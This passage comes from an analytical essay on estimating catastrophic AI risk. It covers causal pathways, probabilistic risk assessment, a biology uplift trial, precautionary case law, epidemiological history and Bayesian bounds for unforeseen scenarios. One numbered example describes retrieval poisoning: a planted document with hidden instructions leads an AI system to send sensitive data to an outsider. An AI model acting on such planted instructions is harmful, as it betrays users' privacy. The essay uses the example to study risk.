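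This is an advantage, but it doesn't make the total accurate. If each percentage could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the number of injuries could be anywhere from 0.2 to 135 a year. The extremes require all three errors to go the same way, which is unlikely if the errors are independent but more likely if one optimistic expert supplied all three figures. Touzet and colleagues, who favour quantifying AI risk, warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. The argument shows that a pathway makes an estimate easier to criticise, but not that estimates are impossible without one.

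### How AI risk modellers build a pathway

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, objects that people mostly describe such risks vaguely, without the steps that lead from present systems to a catastrophe. Chin therefore draws a flowchart for each of six kinds of catastrophe, including biological attack and loss of control. For a biological attack, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The flowcharts show the steps from hazard to event to consequence but give no probabilities, so they satisfy only the demand to describe a pathway.

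Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, pair each scenario with an estimate. They think a good scenario includes the initiating hazard, the conditions it needs, the intermediate events in causal order, and the points where existing safeguards may succeed or fail. In their view, AI companies mostly skip the scenario and measure what their models can do. A capability score is only an input to a risk model because it leaves out who would use the capability, against whom, and how successfully.

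Experts have to estimate much of what the tests don't measure. Touzet and colleagues describe how Murray (2025) showed cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, then asked how likely attackers with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. The experts were estimating the probability of a single step in a pathway, which is a narrower task than judging how dangerous the model is.

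*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a more elaborate method, based on techniques that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft. It divides a pathway into six elements. One of the paper's examples is an attack on an AI system that looks things up in a store of documents.

1. The system can take in documents from outside. This is the source of the pathway.
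2. An attacker can plant a document with misleading data or hidden instructions. This is the hazard closest to the source.
3. The system adds the document to its store, an intermediate step.
4. The system later retrieves the document while answering a routine question, and acts on it. This is how the problem spreads.
5. The system sends sensitive data to an outsider. This is the hazard closest to the harm.
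6. Somebody's privacy suffers. This is the area of life where the harm occurs.

Assessors trace pathways in both directions. Forward tracing starts from something the system can do and follows the possible consequences. For the dosing chatbot, an assessor would start from the fact that it answers medical questions and soon find that it could give a wrong dose. Backward tracing starts from the harm and looks for what must have happened before it. A child with liver damage has swallowed too much medicine, perhaps because a parent used the wrong spoon or because two parents each gave a dose. The wrong-spoon pathway is easier to find by working backward, since it doesn't include a wrong answer from the chatbot.

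To estimate a pathway, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply conditional probabilities. A simple case of misuse has three:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

A company's capability tests inform only the first factor. The assessors place each likelihood in one of nine bands, from at least one in ten to less than one in a trillion, rather than seeking an exact value, and they write down their evidence and assumptions. They may use theory or expert judgement where nobody has observed a step. The method therefore requires a description and a rough probability, but not direct observation.

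When assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, the method uses the highest estimate. It also summarises each group of scenarios by the highest risk level among them, so that averaging doesn't hide a severe risk. Neither rule accounts for the number of pathways. If ten independent pathways each have a 1% probability of leading to the same harm, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, but the highest of the ten estimates is still 1%. A separate table counts the scenarios at each level, but a reader has to notice that several of them end in the same harm. Wisakanto and colleagues also concede that their method cannot fully deal with risks nobody has thought of.

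### Finding a place for a safeguard

A person who accepts a risk estimate may still want a causal pathway in order to reduce the risk. The argument is that a safeguard works by interrupting a step in the pathway, so people who cannot name the steps cannot place a safeguard, and a warning that leads to no safeguard is of little use. This supports requiring a description of the pathway, but it supports requiring evidence and probabilities only when someone has to choose between several safeguards.

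Engineers make the idea precise with a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from an accident through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They look for the smallest combinations sufficient to cause the accident. For the overdose, one such combination is a dangerous answer, a parent who doesn't check it, and a child whom that dose can injure. Removing any one of the three blocks this pathway. The company could make the chatbot ask for the child's weight, or tell parents to read the label before measuring a dose. If it had only a warning that chatbots harm children, it would have no reason to choose either measure over an unrelated one.

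But some safeguards work without a pathway. Engineers can replace a flammable material without knowing what would have ignited it, and a company can withdraw a chatbot without knowing how it injures people. Chin offers less drastic examples alongside the flowcharts. If the danger comes from people who intend harm, a company can check who its customers are and protect the model against theft, whatever those people plan to do. Such measures can cost more than a targeted one or block harmless uses, so a described pathway often saves money, but this doesn't show that every safeguard requires one.

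Describing a pathway helps less when an opponent can choose another. Parents who overdose a child because of a chatbot's mistake do so by accident, so correcting the chatbot doesn't send them looking for another pathway, as blocking an attacker might. Touzet and colleagues point out that a hundred failed attacks can inform the next one. Wisakanto and colleagues think that advanced AI systems may find failures that their designers never considered. If they are right, a safeguard on one pathway reduces the total risk by less than that pathway's share, because some of the risk moves to other pathways.

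The argument is also about what makes a warning useful, which is separate from whether it is true. If a ship's crew is told there is a leak but not where it is, they don't know where to patch it, but the ship is still more likely to sink.

### Testing one step

Khlaaf objected in September because she wanted claims that somebody could prove or disprove. A prediction that AI will somehow cause a catastrophe at some time is consistent with anything that happens before the catastrophe. If the prediction includes a causal pathway, people can test some of its steps without waiting for the catastrophe. Anyone who thinks laws should rest on claims open to correction therefore has a reason to demand a description of the pathway and evidence for at least the steps that people can safely test. Keeping claims open to correction does not require a probability for every step.

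In one much-discussed pathway, a malicious person with no training in biology asks an AI model for help, learns to make a dangerous virus and releases it. Testing the whole sequence would be unethical, but researchers can test whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did so in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

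The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing virus particles. In the last task, the participants made a virus that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein.

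Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter and with AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with a success rate this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

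Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. After seeing that successes were rare, the team built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimates that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

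Before anybody had good evidence about this step, a companion survey asked biology experts and experienced forecasters to predict the trial's result. They expected success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, and both figures were much too high. An analyst who put their forecast into a pathway and left every other step unchanged would have estimated that AI multiplies the risk from untrained attackers by 27/12, or 2.25. With the pooled estimate from the trial, the multiplier would be about 1.4, and the data are also consistent with a reduction. This is a good reason to ask for evidence as well as numbers, even when experts provide the numbers for one clearly defined step.

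The trial could overstate or understate what people can do with AI. A real attempt would be harder, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they performed the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The models were from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the end. Hong and colleagues therefore say that their result may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. AI companies have since replaced those models. Srivastava proposes that evidence about an AI system carry an expiry date and a record of the exact configuration tested, and by that standard this trial needs repeating.

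Even a stronger negative result would have refuted only one pathway. If AI gave beginners no help, it might still help a trained biologist, or cause mass death by some means other than a virus. A test matters more when more pathways share the step being tested. Evidence that laboratory work remains difficult is relevant to every scenario in which somebody has to make a virus by hand, but not to Soares's prediction that an AI would find methods nobody has imagined.

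Gathering evidence also takes time. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that people who wait for empirical evidence before acting will systematically neglect risks from AI. Their concern is hard to dismiss when a harm would leave no chance to correct the mistake. But untested steps remain uncertain even then, and the forecasts for the trial show the danger of treating them as more certain than they are.

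### Imagined harms and imagined benefits

Hansson has criticised what he calls arguments from mere possibility, in which someone draws a conclusion about an action just because it might have a certain effect. His example is a second bridge between Sweden and Denmark. A decision to build it might lead to a nuclear war through some chain of events that nobody can foresee, but so might a decision not to build it, so neither possibility helps anyone decide.

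The argument against such reasoning has three premises. If the bare possibility of a harm is a reason against an action, the bare possibility of an equally large benefit is just as good a reason for it. With enough imagination, people can find both for almost any action. And reasons that support both sides equally cannot guide a choice. In terms of expected value, a harm of size x and a benefit of the same size cancel if each has the same probability p:

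p × (−x) + p × x = 0

An AI might trick somebody into making a deadly virus, as Larsen suggested, but an AI might also design a vaccine against one. For such cases, Hansson proposes asking whether the action might just as well have the opposite effect, and whether not taking the action might just as well lead to the same harm.

Breaking the tie requires a reason to think that one outcome is more likely or much larger than the other. Describing a pathway isn't enough, because anyone who can tell a detailed story about the virus can tell an equally detailed one about the vaccine. The argument therefore supports a demand for evidence, although people sometimes use it to demand a described pathway instead.

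That evidence doesn't have to concern the steps of a pathway. Hansson himself names features of an action that can justify extra caution when nobody knows the probabilities. The action may be new, its effects may have no natural limit in space or time, or it may disturb a complex system that is in balance. Releasing a foreign species of earthworm has more of these features than building a bridge does, so it deserves more caution, even if people cannot say what the worms would do. Releasing a powerful AI system worldwide is arguably more like releasing the earthworms than building the bridge.

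The cancellation also assumes that the harm and the benefit are equally probable, which doesn't follow from the fact that nobody knows either probability. Someone who dismisses a vague fear because an equally vague hope balances it is therefore making a claim about the world that needs evidence too.

### The precautionary principle and the Pfizer judgment

Courts have had to decide how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious danger before science has fully established it. In the version governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. But if the mere possibility of harm were enough to trigger the principle, authorities could use it to forbid anything, including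 the precautions themselves.

The EU's Court of First Instance addressed this problem in September 2002 in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, Case T-13/99. Farmers had been adding small doses of virginiamycin, an antibiotic, to animal feed to make the animals grow faster. The Council of the European Union withdrew permission for this use, and Pfizer, the manufacturer, sued. The Council feared a pathway in which bacteria in the animals would become resistant to the drug, the resistance would reach bacteria that infect people, and related antibiotics would then fail in hospitals. Scientists disagreed about whether resistance passed from animals to people, and the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had seen no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that first raised the concern.

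The court ruled against Pfizer. It held that authorities may not base a preventive measure on a purely hypothetical view of the risk, founded on scientifically unverified conjecture. But it did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real or of how serious it would be. The scientific data available when the authorities acted had to adequately support the conclusion that there was a risk, and they did not have to wait until patients were harmed. They could also depart from their scientific committee's opinion, as long as they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard.

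The court also distinguished risk from hazard and defined risk in terms of the probability of harm, but it did not require the Council to calculate a probability for each step. Its standard was closest to the demand for evidence, though it allowed gaps. The Council could describe its pathway, but anyone can do that by speculating in enough detail, and a description alone would not have been enough to uphold the ban.

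The judgment is a limited guide to the dispute about AI, because the court was deciding when public authorities may restrict a product. Research, monitoring and voluntary testing don't restrict businesses in the same way, and a government can reasonably fund them on weaker evidence. But Xing was talking about lawmakers, and the court required scientific support for measures such as bans. By that standard, Larsen would need data in addition to his story, and Hubinger would need data to support his 10%, though neither would have to prove that the catastrophe was coming.

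## Estimating risk when the pathway is unknown

Data can show that something is harmful before anyone can explain how. The best-known cases come from medicine, where writers usually call the steps from a cause to an illness the mechanism.

### Deaths counted before anyone could explain them

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. From 1841 to 1846 about 10% of mothers died in the doctors' clinic, most of them from childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the midwives' clinic. Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician in the doctors' clinic, concluded that his colleagues were carrying particles from corpses on their hands when they went from dissections to deliveries. In May 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 the clinic's death rate was a little over 1%. He had a rough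 idea of how the particles reached the mothers but could not say what they did in the body, because nobody had yet shown that bacteria cause disease.

The London doctor John Snow described a better comparison in *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855). He believed that people caught cholera by swallowing a poison from other patients, often in drinking water. Two companies, the Southwark and Vauxhall and the Lambeth, had competed to supply water in south London, so their pipes ran down the same streets and neighbours often had different suppliers. In 1849 both took sewage-laden water from the Thames. In 1852 the Lambeth moved its works upriver, beyond the reach of London's sewage, but the Southwark and Vauxhall did not. As far as Snow could tell, the two companies' customers in these streets did not differ in wealth, occupation or housing.

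When cholera returned in July 1854, he proceeded as follows.

1. He obtained the addresses of people who had died of cholera from the General Register Office.
2. He visited the houses in every district that the Lambeth Company reached, while a colleague covered districts that only its rival supplied.
3. He asked which company supplied each house. Many residents did not know, because their landlords paid the bill, so he tested the water with silver nitrate. The Southwark and Vauxhall water had about 40 times as much salt.
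4. He divided the deaths by the number of houses that each company supplied, which he took from a return to Parliament.

| Company | Houses | Deaths in first 4 weeks | Per 10,000 houses | Deaths in first 7 weeks | Per 10,000 houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwark and Vauxhall | 40,046 | 286 | 71 | 1,263 | 315 |
| Lambeth | 26,107 | 14 | 5 | 98 | 37 |

In the first four weeks the death rate was about 14 times as high in houses with the polluted water. The ratio later fell to between eight and nine, which Snow attributed to other ways cholera spreads once an epidemic is under way. In 1849, when both companies supplied water contaminated with sewage, the Lambeth Company's districts had suffered as much as those that only Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, so the Lambeth districts had not simply been healthier all along.

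Of the 286 deaths, 171 were in areas where the Lambeth Company had no customers, and those areas may have been unhealthy for other reasons, which weakens the comparison. Where both companies had customers, there were 115 deaths in houses supplied by the other company and 14 in houses supplied by Lambeth, but Snow didn't know how many houses each company supplied there, so he could not calculate death rates. Still, a difference this large would be hard to explain if the water played no part.

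In his 1965 lecture *The Environment and Disease*, Bradford Hill reported yearly death rates from lung cancer among doctors. The rate was 0.07 per 1,000 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. The heaviest smokers died of lung cancer at 32 times the rate of non-smokers. Hill argued that any other cause would have to track the number of cigarettes so closely that researchers should easily find it. Scientists by then had some evidence about the mechanism, including substances in smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals, but they were far from a full account.

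Hill's most striking example was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 died of lung cancer, when national death rates would have predicted one. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when even one such death would have been unusual. Deaths from causes other than cancer were slightly below the expected number. All the excess cancer deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes, and nobody who joined after some changes at the refinery in 1923 developed nasal cancer. Hill regarded the figures as proof of a grave hazard even though no one had identified the substance responsible.

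### Whether a causal claim needs a mechanism

Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another, such as the strength of the association and whether the harm increases with the dose. Biological plausibility was on the list, but he called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on what biologists know at the time. He mentioned a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it ridiculous for a ship's passenger to blame typhus on vermin, although lice do spread typhus. Hill asked only that a causal explanation not seriously conflict with known facts.

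He also thought the evidence people need before acting depends on the consequences of a mistake. Slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, because a wrong suspicion would do little harm. Asking people to give up smoking would require very strong evidence, though not an answer to every critic.

Another reason not to put much weight on plausibility is that people can often think of a plausible explanation for an association once they have seen it, as *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, a 2005 article, points out. A prediction made before the data came in is much more convincing.

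But evidence about mechanisms can also weaken a claim that rests on statistics. According to *Protocol*, a 2025 plan for a review of the evidence on face masks, Hill did not think his own trial had established that the antibiotic streptomycin was effective against tuberculosis. The results were positive, but bacteria could become resistant to the drug.

The philosophers Russo and Williamson (2007) turned this use of mechanisms into a general requirement in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. They argued that causal claims in medicine need both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, which is usually statistical, and evidence of a mechanism that accounts for the difference.

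The dosing chatbot shows why someone might want both. Suppose hospitals find more liver damage among children whose parents use the chatbot. Perhaps these parents consult it because their children are already very ill and taking a lot of medicine, in which case the chatbot may be harmless. Evidence that parents follow its wrong answers would help rule this out. But that evidence would not be enough, because the chatbot might also correct parents' mistakes and prevent more overdoses than it causes.

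The main objection is that doctors have established causes without knowing the mechanism, and critics often cite smoking as an example. In *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), the philosopher Alex Broadbent contrasts a "mechanistic stance", which lets researchers infer a cause only if they have identified the mechanism, with a "black box stance", which lets them infer a cause without considering the mechanism. He argues that the mechanistic stance is a bad method.

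How far this damages Russo and Williamson's thesis depends on how much evidence of a mechanism it requires. Illari, in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous on this point and others. A summary from the University of Kent, where Williamson teaches, describes it as requiring evidence that an appropriate mechanism exists, which is less than evidence of what the mechanism is. The evidence from the nickel refinery could meet this weaker requirement. When excess deaths occur only in certain jobs and disappear after a change in the plant, something in those jobs was very likely causing them. If the thesis requires the details of the mechanism, the refinery evidence is insufficient, and the thesis implies that Hill should have withheld judgement on a hazard that had killed dozens of men.

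The weaker version is therefore closest to the demand that a pathway exist, one of the four demands that a call for a causal pathway can involve. It gives little support to Xing, who wanted the causal chain itself. The stronger version would support him, but it would also have delayed action on the refinery.

These cases do not help Hubinger much either. Semmelweis, Snow and Hill all had deaths to count and a comparison group in which fewer people died. Nobody can count the deaths from a catastrophe that has not happened, and there is no second Earth without AI for comparison. The medical cases show that a record of harm can support a risk estimate when the pathway is unknown, but they do not show how to estimate risk without either one.

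### Scenarios that nobody has thought of

Nuclear engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis, estimated the risk of reactor accidents from a list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic who objected that the real list is infinite, so any analysis must leave something out. The critic was worried about scenarios nobody had thought of, and analyzing the others more carefully would not help.

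Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point about the method but not the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the alternatives also have scenarios that nobody has thought of. This reply is sound but incomplete, since the unlisted scenarios need not be equally serious for each option. Those for a new kind of reactor are probably worse than those for a windmill.

Their answer was the row called "other", a category for all the scenarios not named elsewhere. An analyst estimates its frequency from evidence, as for any named scenario. One piece of evidence, always available, is that no scenario in the category has happened yet. They proposed using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much this record should change the estimate. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible frequencies before considering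 the record, and multiplies it by the probability of the record given each frequency.

Kaplan and Garrick did not give a numerical example, but the calculation is short. If events happen independently at a constant frequency of φ a year, the probability of none in T years is e^(−φT). With a flat prior, which treats all frequencies as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the true frequency is no higher than u is

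P(φ ≤ u) = 1 − e^(−uT)

Setting this to 0.95 gives u = 2.996/T, or about 3/T. After 1,000 reactor-years without an event from the residual category, the analyst can be 95% confident that its frequency is below 0.003 per reactor-year. For a technology that has existed for only three years without a catastrophe, the upper bound is about one event per year, which rules out very little.

Even 1,000 reactor-years are not many by the standards of nuclear safety. Garrick and Johnson (2015), in *Employing the Risk Sciences to Improve the Performance of Complex Engineered Systems*, report an assessment of an American plant in which the average estimate for serious core damage was once in about 4,300 years, or 0.00023 a year. The upper bound of 0.003 for the unlisted scenarios is 13 times that estimate. Some of the gap comes from comparing an upper bound with an average, but the average for the residual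 category, 1/T or 0.001, is still about four times the plant's. The analyst would need about 13,000 reactor-years without an event to bring the upper bound down to 0.00023.

Counting more systems doesn't solve the problem. If a hundred AI systems have each run for three years, the record covers 300 system-years and the bound is 0.01 per system-year. At that rate, the hundred systems together could still produce 0.01 × 100 = 1 event a year.

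### The choice of prior

A flat prior over frequencies gives as much weight to the range from 100 to 101 catastrophes a year as to the range from 0 to 1, which hardly anyone believes about a real technology. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, weights each frequency φ in proportion to 1/√φ, so low frequencies get more weight. An analyst could also argue that the new technology resembles an older one that has gone 1,000 years without a catastrophe, and count those years as well.

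| Prior | Upper bound after 1,000 years | Upper bound after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.003 | 1.0 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0019 | 0.64 |
| Flat, plus 1,000 uneventful years from an older technology | 0.0015 | 0.003 |

After 1,000 years the three priors give bounds within a factor of two of each other. After three years they differ by a factor of more than 300, and nearly all of the difference comes from whether the analyst accepts the comparison with the older technology. That depends on whether the analyst thinks AI is like earlier software or unlike anything before, which Bayes' theorem cannot settle. A prior that gives equal weight to every factor of ten, however small the frequency, gives no bound when nothing has happened, because it puts unlimited weight on frequencies close to zero.

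*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those engineers gave before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. It argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are normal in risk management. People have to work with them whenever they can't avoid a choice, since doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good reason to use a judgement when there is nothing better, but not to present it as if it came from the historical record.

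### Problems with a count of zero

Kaplan and Garrick point out that if an unlisted scenario had happened, analysts would have added it to the list, so the count for the residual category is zero by definition. Suppose reactors had ten surprising accidents in 1,000 reactor-years, and analysts added each one to the list afterwards. The residual category would still have a count of zero and an upper bound of 0.003 per reactor-year, even though surprises had occurred at a rate of 0.01. A better method would be to take an old list and count the later accidents it omitted. The same could be done with a list of AI failures from a few years ago, and a high count would be a reason to expect more surprises.

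The formula also assumes that the frequency stays the same. This is reasonable for a plant that runs in much the same way for decades, but AI companies replace their models within months. Suppose the frequency doubles every year, from φ in the first year to 2φ in the second and 4φ in the third. The expected number of events over three years is 7φ, and the 95% bound on φ is 3/7, or 0.43. The frequency in the fourth year is 8φ, so its bound is 3.4 events a year, compared with 1 if the frequency were constant. If safeguards were improving faster than the models were becoming dangerous, the bound would be lower than 1. An uneventful past is therefore weaker evidence about AI than about an old reactor, unless someone can show that the conditions have not changed. It is arguably weaker still for human extinction, since no one would be alive to record the event.

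In later work, Garrick and Johnson require the set of triplets to include all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. This makes the problem of omissions harder to avoid, because an analyst cannot check whether a scenario is unimportant without having thought of it. Adding an "other" row makes the list logically complete, but the analyst learns nothing new about what could go wrong.

*Risk Analysis and Decision Theory* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2014) argues that people who treat risk as a concept independent of any decision lose the justification that decision theory could give their analysis. The paper therefore matches each of Kaplan and Garrick's scenarios to an event in decision theory and compares options by expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. People can use this method to factor the probability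 of the residual category into a decision, but not to estimate that probability.

Aven's complaint that a probability can hide how little people know applies especially here. The table of priors lists 0.003 twice, once based on 1,000 years of experience with the technology itself and once on three years of experience and an analogy. A set of triplets that contained only the number would not distinguish the two estimates.

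### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An analyst can also list the right scenarios and then reason badly about them. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

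P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(¬A) × P(X | ¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose that there is a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if there is one. Then

P(X) = 0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so calculating the original figure more precisely would barely change the total.

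One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model estimating that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are also never retracted. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying errors that need not change a conclusion.

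To estimate the chance of a flaw, they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For an asteroid, the theory could be Newton's account of gravity, the model would specify the positions and speeds of the asteroid and the planets, and the calculations would give the chance of a collision. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

where T and M mean that the theory and the model are adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. With values of 0.999, 0.99 and 0.999, the argument has about a 1.2% chance of a flaw. If everything else in the example stays the same, the probability of the catastrophe rises to about 12 in a million.

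Doubt about an argument can raise or lower most estimates. But it will usually raise an estimate of one in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher, and it will usually lower a very high estimate. An intermediate case is an argument for a 10% chance of extinction, such as Hubinger might give. If there is a 50% chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of extinction if it is, the total is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001, or about 5%. The possibility of error halves this estimate, though it multiplied the report's estimate by a thousand. It is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who confidently dismisses a catastrophe than for someone who gives it a moderate probability.

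A second, independent argument can greatly reduce the possibility of error, though it can't remove it. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls to about two in a billion. The improvement is smaller when the arguments share a theory or a set of data, as arguments about the same danger often do.

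The weakest number in the calculation is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, because someone has to choose it without a pathway, as with the residual category. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far smaller than any plausible chance of an error in the reasoning. But an error would not by itself make a black hole likely, so the total depends heavily on the chosen probability of disaster given an error. If the chance of an error is one in 1,000, the total is one in a million when the chance of disaster given an error is also one in 1,000, and one in 10¹⁵ when it is one in a trillion.

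Physicists have another argument that covers pathways nobody has thought of. For billions of years, cosmic rays have hit the Earth at energies above the collider's, and the Earth has survived. This is again an argument from an uneventful record, with a far larger T, and it also depends on the conditions being the same. Critics objected that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made by the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists therefore had to extend the argument to stars dense enough to have stopped the black holes made by cosmic rays.

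### Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord assigned probabilities to residual categories of risk as well as to named ones. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) within a century. His estimates included 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" human-made risks and 1 in 50 for "other" human-made risks. The total for all risks was 1 in 6. He described the figures as rough and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

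Only the "unforeseen" row matches Kaplan and Garrick's residual category, since "other" can include known dangers. If the risks in the two rows are independent, they combine to about 5%, nearly a third of the total.

Ord could not have derived his 1 in 30 from the historical record. If the period of dangerous human-made technology began with the first nuclear weapons in 1945, it had lasted 75 years when he published the book. With a flat prior, the upper bound would be 3/75, or 0.04 a year, which is more than 100 times the yearly frequency that his figure implies. His estimate is therefore mostly a prior judgement. History does give some support for making the number fairly large. Few people in 1920 would have listed nuclear war or engineered viruses as threats to humanity, so a list from 2020 probably has omissions too. This supports including the row, but it isn't enough to choose between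 1 in 30 and 1 in 300.

In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord revisited the risks from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen since *The Precipice* was published and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he could point to lower emissions forecasts and the war in Ukraine as evidence. An estimate for unforeseen risks is much harder to revise because no one knows which news is relevant to it.

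A row called "other" in a list of failures is also hard to act on. Garrick and Johnson describe a nuclear plant whose designers used a list of named failures to decide what to change. At first, eliminating failures of one cooling-water system would have cut the frequency of core damage by 32%. By the next round of analysis, eliminating them would have cut it by less than 1%, and the overall frequency of a core melt had fallen to 30% of its original level. After four rounds, the overall frequency was at 6% of that level. The designers could do this because each row named a system or an operator action. Given a row called "other", they might decide to build a stronger containment building or keep the plant further from a city, but they could not use it to work out which pump to replace.

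## How perception enters the definition of risk

Perception could enter the definition of risk in three ways. An observer's knowledge could determine the probability, people's feelings about a kind of harm could determine how much it counts, or a danger could become a risk only when people see it as one. Two useful tests of these ideas are a real danger that nobody perceives, such as an odorless poisonous gas, and a danger that people fear but that does not exist, such as witchcraft.

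### What the observer knows

Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked whether reaching in was risky, he would have said "of course not", while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer. They dislike the phrase "perceived risk" because it suggests that an absolute risk also exists. Whenever people try to identify that absolute risk, they say, it "always ends up being somebody else's perceived risk".

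For Kaplan and Garrick, risk is relative to evidence and not a matter of taste, so rational people with the same evidence must agree about it. They quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought that a probability is subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, but objective because it doesn't depend on anyone's personality. The man and a witness disagree only because the witness saw the snake go in, and the witness can settle the matter by telling him. "Somebody else's perceived risk" can therefore be a much better estimate than one's own.

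The claim that rational observers must agree is less convincing when there is little evidence. Suppose two neighbours hear a rattle in the mailbox. Beforehand, one put the chance of a snake at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in 10. If the sound is 100 times as likely with a snake as without one, their estimates should rise to about 9% and 92% by Bayes' theorem. If they then glimpse scales through the slot, a sight 1,000 times as likely with a snake, the estimates reach 99% and 99.99%. Their starting points made a large difference after the rattle but hardly any after the scales. Hubinger and his critics are closer to the neighbours who have heard only the rattle. Kaplan and Garrick could reply that the neighbours must have had different background information. On the more permissive view that rational people can disagree, the risk estimate depends partly on the person.

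Now suppose the snake had crawled in by itself and nobody knew. No observer would have given a bite a high probability, but the man could still have been bitten. In Kaplan and Garrick's own terms, the snake is a hazard whether or not anyone knows about it, and the frequency of bites among people who reach into mailboxes containing rattlesnakes can be measured. When people later say that he ran a great risk without knowing it, they are assessing his action with the evidence they have now.

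For the opposite case, suppose a prankster tells the man there is a snake in his empty mailbox. On the man's evidence, reaching in is risky, and he is sensible to fetch a stick. If he then looks inside, his perception matters because it gives him new information. Once he sees that the mailbox is empty, any fear he still feels doesn't create a risk, because a rational observer with the same evidence would no longer expect a bite.

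Information can also change the outcome, which is why Kaplan and Garrick count awareness as a safeguard. If people take precautions after a warning about AI and no catastrophe follows, the warning may still have been right.

### Dread and outrage

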